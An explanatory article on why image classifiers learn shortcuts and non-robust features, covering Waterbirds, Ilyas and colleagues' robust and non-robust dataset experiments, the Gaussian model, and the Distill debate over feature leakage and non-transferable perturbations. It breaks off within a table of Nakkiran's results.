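# Why vision models learn non-robust features instead of the intended concepts, and how benchmarks can show it

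## What does it mean for a vision model to learn the wrong feature?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers collect correctly labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels, without anyone writing rules for telling one bird from another.

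During training, the network acquires features. A feature is any function from an image to a number that a model can use as evidence for a label, such as how blue the lower half of the image is or how closely a patch resembles a webbed foot. The people who set the task usually want the label to reflect one property, called the intended concept, which here is the kind of bird. Features that belong to the intended concept are core features. A network has learned the wrong feature when its answers depend on another property that correlated with the label in the training images. If that property stops predicting the label when conditions change, it is a shortcut. Much of the literature uses "spurious feature" or "spurious correlation" for roughly the same thing.

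### Why the usual test cannot tell

The standard training procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the parameters

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The formula contains the average error and nothing else. No term in it depends on why an answer was right, and an unusual picture has the same weight, $1/n$, as a typical one.

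Researchers check whether a network has merely memorised its training pictures by measuring its accuracy on pictures set aside at random before training. This works well for detecting memorisation, but it can fail to show which feature the network learned. Suppose every waterbird in the whole collection appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background then give identical answers on every training and test picture, so their losses and test scores are equal. Adding more pictures from the same source, however many, would not change this. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that the training objective leaves performance on a different distribution underspecified by definition, because it measures error only on the original one.

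*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) provides the general framing of this problem. It sorts possible decision rules by the tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out data from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts pass both tests but fail when the data change in a systematic way. The intended solution passes all three tests. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

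*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a model that relies on a shortcut can do well on held-out data. In the first, the shortcut adds predictive power. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, possibly using information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate classifier on such photographs has to use the ink. In the second, the object alone is enough to determine the label, but many different predictors share the best accuracy, and training returns an arbitrary one of them. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks identical except for the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters, could score alike on held-out data and still behave quite differently in new conditions.

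### Waterbirds

The example that recurs most often in this literature is a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and everything else is a landbird. In the training set about 95% of the birds of each kind sit on the matching background. In the test set each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists the counts for each group:

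| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Answer of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | right |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the training distribution, an average accuracy of 95.0%. Always answering "landbird" would score 76.8% on the same distribution, so the rule's 95.0% could be mistaken for an ability to recognize birds. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. For this rule it is 0%, because the rule gets every mismatched image wrong. On the balanced test set, the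 rule scores exactly 50%.

Getting the rare cases right also improves the training objective very little. A model that misclassifies every waterbird in a forest, and nothing else, loses 1.2 points of average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these data. After one pass through the training set, it reached 93.8% average test accuracy and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what a background-only rule would score. (They weight the average by each group's share of the training set, not the balanced test set, so errors on rare groups have little effect on it.) With a strong penalty on large parameters, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. When trained to convergence with ordinary settings, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst group, against 97.3%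 on average. These scores alone do not prove that the background causes the whole gap. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, and a general tendency to predict "landbird" would also lower accuracy on the worst group.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with limits as a benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that it does well on their criteria for a valid benchmark, yet the training method that ranks first on it ranks second-worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. A model that never trained on the skewed set may also misclassify the test images simply because pasted birds look odd. *SpurLens* (2025) raises this concern about testing multimodal language models on them. Waterbirds is useful for showing how a model comes to rely on the wrong feature, but it gives little evidence of how common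 the problem is elsewhere.

### Whose intention?

Nothing in the Waterbirds images marks the bird as the intended feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut, and got similar results. Which feature is intended depends on what people want from the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues likewise describe the intended rule as being "in the eye of the beholder".

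In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning papers rarely use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Far more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not what a human would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons. One of Bell and Wang's examples is a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a kind of fish. It comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used to train many vision models. ImageNet has a label for the fish and none for "angler", so the angler counts as irrelevant, even though he probably mattered to the person who took the picture.

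Saying that a classifier has learned a shortcut is meaningful, but incomplete without stating the classifier's purpose and the conditions under which it has to work. Bell and Wang point out that no rule holds up under every conceivable change of data, so anyone who requires a feature to "generalise" has to specify to what data. In formal work, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified definition of a shortcut. It defines a feature as a shortcut relative to another feature, as judged by the model's errors on images where the two conflict.

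### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a network mislabels a gull in a bamboo forest as a "landbird". This error could have at least three different causes inside the network.

The network may never have learned the concept. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic images in which two properties, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then tested how well they could read each property from the network's internal activations. In AlexNet, an early image network, colour was almost perfectly readable and shape much less so. At some layers, shape was even harder to read than in an untrained network, so training had removed shape information that random parameters preserved.

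A model may also learn the intended concept but give more weight to another feature. The last layer of a typical classifier adds up weighted evidence. If the gull's shape contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the bamboo contributes −3, the model predicts "landbird", but it would predict "waterbird" if the bamboo were removed. Kirichenko and colleagues observed this pattern in a network they trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the same kind of birds against plain grey. A later section describes how retraining only the last layer can make use of the concept the network has already learned. However, the network had already trained on ImageNet, so much of its knowledge of birds may have come from there rather than from Waterbirds.

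How often the concept survives in this way is an open question. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls the assumption that a network learns both features "highly nontrivial". For a two-layer network on a simple logical task, it proves that the shortcut competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it, and that the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is at its maximum. The two conditions, "never learned" and "outweighed", can also occur together in one network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data, layer by layer, and finds that shallow layers contribute mostly to encoding the shortcut and deep layers mostly to forgetting the core feature. It therefore seems better to think of the two conditions as the ends of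 a scale.

In the remaining case, the network has learned the concept and uses it, but only under the conditions its training pictures covered. This can happen without any rival cue. A network might recognise gulls from the side on any background but miss a gull photographed from below. Geirhos and colleagues collect results in which rotating an object, or shifting the picture by a few pixels, completely changes a network's answer. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) describes both convolutional networks and newer transformer designs as still susceptible to slight changes in viewpoint from their training data.

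Not everyone makes this last distinction. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) lists unfamiliar poses among the failures that come from shortcuts. Real test sets often mix the two kinds of failure as well. The paper cites a 40–45% drop in the accuracy of object detectors on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that varies background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. If the bamboo outweighed the gull in the model's prediction, a grey background corrects the error, but it does not help the model recognise the gull seen from below. If the concept is missing from the network altogether, a linear probe (a simple linear classifier trained on the network's activations)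 will fail to find it.

### Two meanings of "brittle"

People call a feature brittle for two reasons that are easy to confuse. A shortcut fails when the setting changes, for example when images have new backgrounds or come from a new hospital or camera. A non-robust feature fails under a tiny, deliberately computed change to the pixels that a human viewer would normally not notice. The next section defines non-robust features formally.

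Being a shortcut and being non-robust are separate properties. A lake in the background is a shortcut on Waterbirds, even though it fills much of the picture and no faint change in brightness would make a person see a forest instead. A subtle pattern in a bird's plumage might predict the species on every continent, yet a small change to the pixels could easily erase it. A feature can also be both a shortcut and non-robust. Geirhos and colleagues count nearly invisible high-frequency patterns among the shortcuts that datasets offer, and they regard adversarial examples, images altered by such tiny computed changes, as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. *Natural Jammers* (2026) says the prevailing view is that non-robust features are "spurious shortcuts".

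Vulnerability to tiny changes in an image and reliance on its background appear to be separate problems, because reducing the first can worsen the second. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to be as hard as possible within a fixed size limit. They froze each network's features, fitted a new last layer on Waterbirds, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatching backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than for an ordinarily trained network in every case where the size limit applied to the perturbation's overall length (the $\ell_2$ norm), and in 60% of cases where it applied to the largest change in any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

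The explanation starts from a linear model with weights $\theta$. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can increase the size of the model's error by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $q$ depends on which norm limits the attack. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut always take the same value. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature alone gives $\|\theta\|_2 = 1$. Putting ½ on each gives the same predictions with $\|\theta\|_2 \approx 0.71$, so the model does better under an $\ell_2$ attack when it uses both. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the sum of the absolute weights matters instead. That sum is 1 either way, so using the shortcut helps only if it has a larger scale than the core feature. The theory assumes that core features and shortcuts are cleanly separate inputs, which they seldom are in photographs, but the difference it predicts between the two kinds of attack also appeared on Waterbirds.

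Moayeri and colleagues also found a shortcut that made networks harder to attack. They gave small images a slight red or green tint that correlated with the label. The more reliable the tint was in training, the higher the accuracy under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. So the relation between the two kinds of brittleness varies from case to case and has to be tested empirically. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies two factors that affect it: how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label, and how easily each feature separates the classes.

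## What are non-robust features, and how were they found?

Researchers could produce adversarial examples for several years before they agreed on why the examples exist. Early explanations blamed overfitting or the nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so many tiny pixel changes in the right directions add up to a large change in the output. All these explanations treat the vulnerability as a defect of the model.

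Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbation often changes something that predicts the label. On their account, ordinary photographs contain non-robust features, which are patterns that people do not notice but that help a classifier label new images correctly. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use these features, and an attacker can then reverse them with a very small change.

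### The definitions

The formal definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is either −1 or +1. Training and test images $x$ and their labels come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over $\mathcal{D}$, so that they can compare features.

A feature is **$\rho$-useful**, for some $\rho > 0$, if

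$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and labels from $\mathcal{D}$. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how closely the feature follows the label.

A useful feature is **$\gamma$-robustly useful**, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

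Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes whose overall length is at most $\epsilon$. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest value the attacker can reach. The attacker picks the most damaging change for each image separately, and the feature must still correlate with the label after these changes.

A **useful, non-robust feature** meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Its average under attack is therefore negative, which means that the attack makes the feature point, on average, to the wrong label.

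A feature is robust or non-robust only relative to a stated set of changes, so a feature that is robust to small changes may not be robust to larger ones. Ilyas and colleagues expect people to find non-robust features incomprehensible, since people hardly react to such small changes, but this is an inference. The definition itself includes nothing about human vision. For tasks with more than two classes, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna et al., 2026) has each feature return one number per class and uses the number for the correct class in place of $y \cdot f(x)$.

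In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big).$$

Standard training minimises only the average error, so it rewards two features equally if they predict the label equally well, even if one is a tail or an ear and the other is a pattern that a change of one brightness step would reverse. Adversarial training uses the largest loss that any permitted change can cause, so it penalises reliance on non-robust features.

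### A hundred weak cues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described a simple kind of data in which accuracy and fragility go together. Each example has one strong cue and many weak ones, say 100. The strong cue equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak cue is 0.3 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

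A single weak cue has the right sign only 61.8% of the time. Averaging all 100 cues leaves the mean at 0.3 times the label but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

Now let an attacker move every cue by up to 0.6. Moving each weak cue by 0.6 against the label changes the mean from 0.3 to −0.3, and the accuracy of the average drops to about 0.1%. The strong cue, when it is right, only moves from 1 to 0.4 and keeps its sign. Applying the definitions to these numbers, after rescaling each feature to variance 1, gives:

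| Feature | Ordinary accuracy | Usefulness | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 95.0% | 0.90 | 95.0% | 0.30 |
| One weak cue | 61.8% | 0.29 | 38.2% | −0.29 |
| Average of 100 weak cues | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.1% | −0.95 |

The average of the weak cues is the best single feature on ordinary data and by far the worst under attack. The attack is hard to spot in any one weak cue because a shift of 0.6 is smaller than the noise. With more cues, an even smaller shift is enough. Tsipras and colleagues show that $d$ weak cues can give 99% accuracy if each has a mean of $3/\sqrt{d}$. For 10,000 cues, as many as the pixels in a 100-by-100 grey image, that mean is 0.03, and a shift of 0.06 reverses its sign.

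Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier has this problem on these data. If its ordinary error rate is $\delta$, its accuracy is at most $19\delta$ against an attacker who can shift every cue by twice the weak mean. A classifier that is right 99% of the time is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. They also prove that, when the weak cues are slightly stronger, a standard linear classifier scores above 99% normally and below 1% under attack, while an adversarially trained one scores 95% in both conditions.

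The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not universal. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a non-robust one. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a similar result for a small convolutional network on artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features. In this setting, standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

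### Two ways to build a non-robust feature

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in real images. Goh considered only linear features, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. For a feature with weights $a$ and an attacker with budget $\epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

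The first term on the right is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the damage an attacker can do. The numerator of the second term, $\|a\|_*$, measures how far one unit of the attacker's budget can move the weighted sum. The denominator, $\|a\|_\Sigma$, measures how much that sum normally varies from image to image. A feature is fragile when an attacker can easily move it further than it normally varies.

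Goh applied this to the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after breaking the images into their main patterns of variation. The fine-grained patterns were less robust than the coarse ones but also less useful. No single pattern stood out as both useful and non-robust, so Goh constructed such features by combining patterns.

The first construction is an ensemble, similar to the average of 100 weak cues above. Goh added up all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, giving each the sign that agreed with the label.

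The second is contamination, which mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, a feature could combine the strong cue from the example above with a faint pixel pattern that is unrelated to the label and normally varies by only 0.1, with both scaled to variance 1. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from the strong cue. But a shift of 0.6 is six times the faint pattern's normal variation, so the usefulness under attack falls to about −4.0. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its fragile part doesn't help predict the label.

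Goh saw this as a flaw in the definition. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the framework allows contaminated features. But they argued that these features can't explain the results of one of the original experiments, the fixed-target version of the second construction below.

### Keeping only the features of a robust model

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. Their first construction builds a training set in which, as far as possible, only the features of a robust network predict the label. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

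1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, against changes of overall length up to 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Let $g(x)$ be the activations in its second-to-last layer, which are the features its final layer uses.
2. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, say a truck, and draw another training image $x_0$ at random, without regard to its label. It might be a frog.
3. Starting from $x_0$, adjust the pixels in 1,000 small steps to minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$, until the robust network's activations for the new image $x_r$ nearly match those for the truck.
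4. Store $x_r$ with the label "truck", and repeat for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on untouched photographs.

The starting image $x_0$ is chosen at random, so it has no relation to the assigned label. Features that the robust network ignores should keep roughly the values they had in $x_0$, which makes them useless for predicting that label. This assumes, as Ilyas and colleagues state, that adjusting the robust network's features leaves the others unchanged. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way but used an ordinarily trained network in step 1.

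| How the network was trained | Ordinary test accuracy | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control dataset, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows the main result. This network was trained without adversarial examples, yet it classified almost half of the test images correctly under an attack that reduced a normal network's accuracy to 4.5%. Since the training procedure was standard, the difference must come from the data. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to build the images, so it is unlikely that the images simply encode the first network's parameters.

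The robustness is only partial. Under the weaker attack, the network's accuracy was about 77% on the constructed images it had trained on, 62% on new images made the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images, so some of the loss comes from the difference between constructed and real photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 84.5% accuracy on ordinary images, but only 2.0% under a stronger attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255.

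To a person, the control images mostly look like the randomly chosen images they started from, so many of their labels look wrong, such as "truck" for a frog. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second construction pursues this directly. Ilyas and colleagues wanted a training set in which only non-robust features link the images to labels that are correct for ordinary photographs. They trained a standard network $C$, and then for every image $x$ with label $y$ they chose a different target $t$ and computed

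$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L_C(x', t),$$

the image within distance $\epsilon$ of the original for which the network's loss on the label $t$ is lowest. On CIFAR-10 the limit was again 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in such an image, this is a change of about two brightness steps out of 255. They stored the altered image with the label $t$, discarded the true label, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary images with their ordinary labels.

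They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a target drawn at random, so a cat may become a "ship" or a "horse". In the fixed version, every class moves to the next one in the list. All cats become "deer", all dogs become "frogs", and so on around the ten classes. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine kinds of animal. The networks scored as follows on ordinary test images:

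| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, always answering "dog" would score about 58% if each of the 203 original categories it draws on contributes equally to the test set, because 118 of them are dogs. The new networks could not have learned to do this from the frequency of the labels, though, since both ways of relabelling move most of the dogs to other classes.

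The fixed-target result is more striking, even though the random-target scores are higher. With random targets, the visible content of an image doesn't predict the assigned label, so the network has little to learn from except the perturbation. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the assigned label perfectly. A network could fit the entire training set by learning rules such as labeling things that look like cats "deer", but it would then get every ordinary test image wrong. The network reached 43.7% accuracy on those images, so it must have relied heavily on the perturbations even though an easy visible rule was available.

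Fixed targets also rule out the possibility that the network succeeds by learning from traces of robust features that the attack adds. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can move by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them at first. The attack moves it by 0.1 towards each assigned label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn from this weak correlation and go on to classify real cats and dogs correctly. If instead every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature's correlation with the assigned label is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so a network that used the feature would get real images wrong. Goh found that this leakage of robust features explains a little of the random-target result and found no sign of it in the fixed-target one (Engstrom,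 Gilmer et al., 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*).

The same reasoning rules out the possibility that the perturbation changed only the useless part of a contaminated feature, which mixes a useless pattern with a useful robust one. The robust part would still have indicated the original class, so the new network would have learned to associate it with the wrong label and failed on ordinary images.

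Two further tests support this reading. Ilyas and colleagues checked the fixed-target network against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. It scored only 16.2%, so its answers matched the true labels much better. They also rebuilt the dataset with perturbations from an adversarially trained network. Networks trained on this version scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. They had learned the visible rule, as expected if a robust network's perturbations contain few useful non-robust features.

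Others have since repeated the experiment. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the fixed-target result with their own code. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found above-chance accuracy with random targets on five medical image datasets. The result is therefore secure, although researchers still dispute whether these features belong to the data or to the networks that reveal them.

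In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) explain mathematically, for a simple case, how such faint perturbations can carry so much information. They prove that in a very wide two-layer network whose parameters hardly move during training, the perturbation for any one image is parallel to a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label, plus a limited remainder. A perturbation that looks like noise can therefore contain information about the whole training set. They also prove that a second network trained on the perturbations alone will agree with the first on inputs that lie far enough from the decision boundaries and meet a further condition. The proof covers two classes and provides little evidence about deep networks such as ResNet-50.

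### Why perturbations transfer

An adversarial perturbation computed for one network often causes errors in another, even if the second has a different architecture and was trained on different images. This is easier to explain if the networks learn the same features than if each network's weaknesses arose by chance during its own training. In the example with 100 weak cues, any two classifiers trained on separate samples will learn to average the weak cues, so the same shift of 0.6 causes errors in both. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this might be why perturbations transfer between networks.

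Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the fixed-target dataset, whose perturbations all came from one ResNet-50. If an architecture readily learns the same non-robust features as that ResNet-50, it should do well on ordinary images after this training, and normally trained networks of the same architecture should be more vulnerable to the ResNet-50's perturbations. Accuracy and vulnerability did rise together across the architectures, both for attacks aimed at any error and for those aimed at a particular wrong label. Five architectures are a small sample, but a different kind of test also supports the idea. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that do not transfer and found that new networks learn nothing useful from them.

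Shared features may not be the only reason adversarial examples transfer between networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute transfer to overlap between features, which occurs because networks store more features than they have dimensions. They find that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps.

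### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for proofs, because photographs are too complicated to calculate exactly how fragile their features are. In this case, each class forms a cloud of points, and the two clouds have the same shape and are centred on opposite sides of the origin. Each cloud follows a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, and may be wide in some directions and thin in others. The classifier learns the centres and the shape from the data and assigns each new point to the cloud more likely to have produced it.

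A two-dimensional example shows where the fragility comes from. Suppose the clouds are centred at (+1, +0.2) and (−1, −0.2), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.05 vertically. The horizontal position alone gives the right class 84% of the time. The vertical position is almost never wrong, because its centres are eight standard deviations apart. The best classifier weights each direction by its centre divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the horizontal and 80 for the vertical. A point at the centre of the positive cloud scores $1 + 16 = 17$. Moving it down by 0.4 changes the score to $1 - 16 = -15$, so the classifier confidently assigns it to the wrong class.

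Ilyas and colleagues prove that this kind of vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a small step in a direction where the data varies little counts as a large one. The attacker's budget limits ordinary distance equally in every direction. For a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when each class varies equally in every direction.

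They also prove that robust training in this setting learns the same centres as standard training but a rounder shape, as if the thin directions contained extra noise. The shape becomes rounder as the attacker's budget grows. The proof applies to a slightly simplified version of the attack, which approaches the real one as the number of dimensions grows. If the classifier in the example treated the vertical standard deviation as 0.5, the vertical weight would fall from 80 to 0.8. The same downward move would then lower the score only from 1.16 to 0.84, and the answer would stay correct. A third theorem shows that the direction in which a robust classifier is most sensitive can lie closer to the line between the two centres. This fits the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that the pixels to which robust networks are most sensitive tend to form patterns that make sense to people.

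In the model, which cue is easier to reverse also depends on how distance is measured. In plain distance, the vertical centres are 0.4 apart and the horizontal ones 2 apart, so the vertical cue is easier to reverse. Measured in standard deviations, the vertical gap is 8 and the horizontal gap is 2, so the vertical cue is harder to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon, because people decide which changes count as small and standard training does not take that decision into account.

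## Do non-robust features belong to the data or to the network?

A perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as a dog could work in two ways. It might add a faint pattern that also appears in photographs of dogs, so that responding to it helps any network trained to recognise dogs. Or it might exploit a fault in that network, such as a large weight on a pattern unrelated to dogs. Better training might remove a fault without reducing accuracy, but a network that stops using a predictive pattern may become less accurate.

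Engstrom and colleagues point out that retraining can distinguish the two cases. If the perturbations exploited only faults in the original network, a new network trained on them would learn a useless pattern and do badly on ordinary photographs. In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the new networks did well. Several researchers questioned how much can be concluded from that result, and in 2019 the online journal Distill published their comments with the replies.

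### Did robust features leak into the perturbations?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much of the result came from robust features that the attack had slightly strengthened. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and kept its ten features, one per class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixels, so Goh could calculate exactly how much an attacker can change it. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the perturbed training images, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

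This classifier scored 23.5% on the random-target images. Goh compares that with a total of 88% and concludes that leaked robust features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points. More complex robust features might explain more. The 88% seems to come from Restricted ImageNet, where Ilyas and colleagues reported 87.9%. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, so the leaked share could be larger than Goh's comparison suggests, although guessing alone would score 10%.

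On the fixed-target images, the same procedure gave 6.8% accuracy, against a total of 44%. The 6.8% is worse than guessing because the robust features in those images point to the wrong class. Goh therefore found it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the fixed-target result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target dataset partly to rule out leakage. The leakage objection still matters for studies that use only random targets, such as Mouton and colleagues' study of medical images.

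Eric Wallace raised a different doubt, that the second network might simply be copying what the first had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the second network learns the first one's features, and said this was their own hypothesis. If those features did not help with new photographs, a network that copied them would fail on new photographs too.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that faults exist as well. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in small steps that lower the network's loss on the target label. Nakkiran added a second term. For an attacked network $f$, ten other networks $f_i$ trained from different random starting values, a true label $y$ and a target $t$, the new attack minimises

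$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)].$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. Using a pattern that all the networks have learned would raise the second term, so the attack has to find a pattern specific to $f$.

Nakkiran tested whether these perturbations also fooled a freshly trained network, then used them to repeat the fixed-target experiment. The last two columns show how well a network trained on the perturbed images classified ordinary photographs, scored first against the true labels and then against the shifted ones.

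| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained: true labels | Retrained: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, up to 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length up to 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

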